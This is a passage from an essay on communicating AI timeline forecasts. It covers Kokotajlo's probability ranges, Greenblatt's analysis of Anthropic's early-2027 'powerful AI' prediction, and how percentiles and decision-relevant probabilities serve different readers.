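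Others complain that the ranges are too wide to exclude anything. Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence, for instance, runs from 2027 to 2195. But the ends of a range show little about where most of the probability is. For AGI, he gave a 10% chance within one year, 50% within four years and 90% only after more than 25. If the probability between one and 25 years were spread evenly, the chance within four years would be only 20%. Publishing just the range would hide how much probability he put on the first few years, which is the most important part of his forecast.

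A wide distribution is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any outcome falls somewhere inside it. Proper scoring rules can penalise unnecessary width, but only once outcomes are known, so forecasters should also publish predictions for the next year or two. A date given without a distribution is not necessarily easier to prove wrong, as a forecast by Anthropic shows.

### Anthropic's date without a probability

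In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could work on their own for days or weeks. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt tried to work out what would count as success or failure for Anthropic's prediction. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but found it hard to tell how likely it thought the predicted outcome was. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while other statements used words such as "could", which might mean only 25%. He also found it unclear whether Anthropic was describing the first powerful AI or a more typical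 later one.

Greenblatt assumed a probability of about 50%. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that can automate practically all AI research, most remote scientific work at any given company, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would consider the prediction false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. He himself estimated the probability at 6%.

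How strongly the outcome will favor one forecast over the other depends on the probability Anthropic meant, which its statement didn't give. The table compares Greenblatt's 6% with three possible meanings of that statement. Each number is the probability the better forecast gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the other forecast gave to it.

| Probability Anthropic had in mind | If powerful AI has not arrived | If it has arrived |
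|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 in Greenblatt's favour | 4 in Anthropic's favour |
| 50% | 1.9 in Greenblatt's favour | 8 in Anthropic's favour |
| 90% | 9 in Greenblatt's favour | 15 in Anthropic's favour |

If Anthropic meant 25%, a miss would hardly count against it, but if it meant 90%, a miss would be strong evidence that its view of AI progress was wrong. Without a stated number, Anthropic could choose the more convenient meaning afterwards.

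Anthropic also published few interim predictions that anyone could check. Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Greenblatt believes this did not come true, though he found the situation complicated. He also considers the share of code that AI writes a poor measure, because Anthropic's employees reported working only 20–40% faster when AI was probably writing most of their code.

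He therefore filled in the missing steps himself by compressing the schedule of *AI 2027* so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. On this path, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. It would also complete most of the company's engineering tasks that take people many months. By December it would fully automate research engineering.

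As of late November 2026, the deadline has not passed, but progress appears well behind that path. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2x in August, although Anthropic's staff had reported 4x in April. At OpenAI, agents still failed at most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, let alone tasks that take months. Kokotajlo's August distribution put only about a 10% chance on an Automated Coder, a lower bar than powerful AI, existing by January 2027.

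Progress has also been faster than Greenblatt expected. He thought AI might make research engineers about twice as fast by early 2027, but Kokotajlo's estimate of the speedup reached that level months earlier. The METR trend Greenblatt relied on predicted an 80% time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, but AI passed three hours in April. If Anthropic's forecast fails, that would therefore not show that the more cautious forecasts were right about the pace.

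### Formats between a date and a full distribution

One compromise is to publish three percentiles, such as the 25th, 50th and 75th. American universities describe their applicants' test scores with a similar range, and many pupils and parents seem to understand it. The reader who asked Ord how to explain timelines to friends objected that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knows. Neither view is based on a test of what people understand.

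Forecasts also need to use the same percentiles to be comparable. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from his 10th to his 90th percentile. In his AXRP interview, Lifland gave his 20th percentile for an Automated Coder, about the end of 2027, and his 75th, in the late 2030s or around 2040. A reader who mistook this for an 80% range would underestimate Lifland's uncertainty.

Forecasters can also give the probability that a milestone arrives by a year that matters for a decision. "About a 28% chance by January 2029" is useful to a US administration whose term ends then, and nobody can mistake it for a mode or a median. If the milestone still hasn't arrived as that date approaches, the probability should usually fall, whereas a median can keep moving later. But different readers need different years. AI Impacts found that researchers give later timelines when a question fixes the year than when it fixes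 the probability, so forecasters should check that their answers to both kinds of question agree.

Words are easier to remember than numbers. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This conveys a range and some uncertainty, but "can't rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 30% chance. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post recommended a fixed vocabulary that assigns each expression a range of probabilities. Such a scale would have clarified what Anthropic meant by "expect", if Anthropic had published it and readers had looked it up.

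Conditions and definitions belong in the same sentence as the number. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues presented their new forecasts as conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. A journalist can still drop the condition, but is less likely to miss it beside the number than in a separate document. Readers also need to know whether a date is a forecast or a target. TechCentral.ie mentions that OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is an internal target with no stated probability of success.

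A short statement can include most of what matters. For example, "In January 2026, Kokotajlo estimated about a one-in-four chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all mental tasks by January 2029, and an even chance that it would by the end of 2030." This includes the forecaster, the date of the forecast, the milestone and two probabilities that readers can compare with a revised forecast. It leaves out the long tail of probability after 2050, which matters a great deal to someone starting a career, though little to a government planning for the next few years.

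### When the 10% point decides

Suppose a government can pay for an emergency team for accidents caused by highly capable AI during 2027 and 2028, or put off the decision until 2029. The team would cost $10 million for the two years and would prevent $200 million of damage if such AI arrived in that time. It is worth its cost if the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5%.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
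|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | end of 2028 | end of 2030 |
| Chance by the end of 2028 | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 2040 | 2033 |
| Expected damage prevented by the end of 2028 | $20 million | $2 million |

A government should pay for the team now if it believes forecaster A, but wait if it believes forecaster B, even though B's median is seven years earlier. If the forecasters published only their medians, the government would probably hurry in response to B's forecast instead of A's.

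Other decisions depend on other parts of the distribution. For Ord's book, the relevant figure is the chance that AI arrives within five years. An investor in a power station that takes 20 years to pay for itself needs to know the probability that AI will not have transformed the economy by then, which neither the 10% point nor the median gives.
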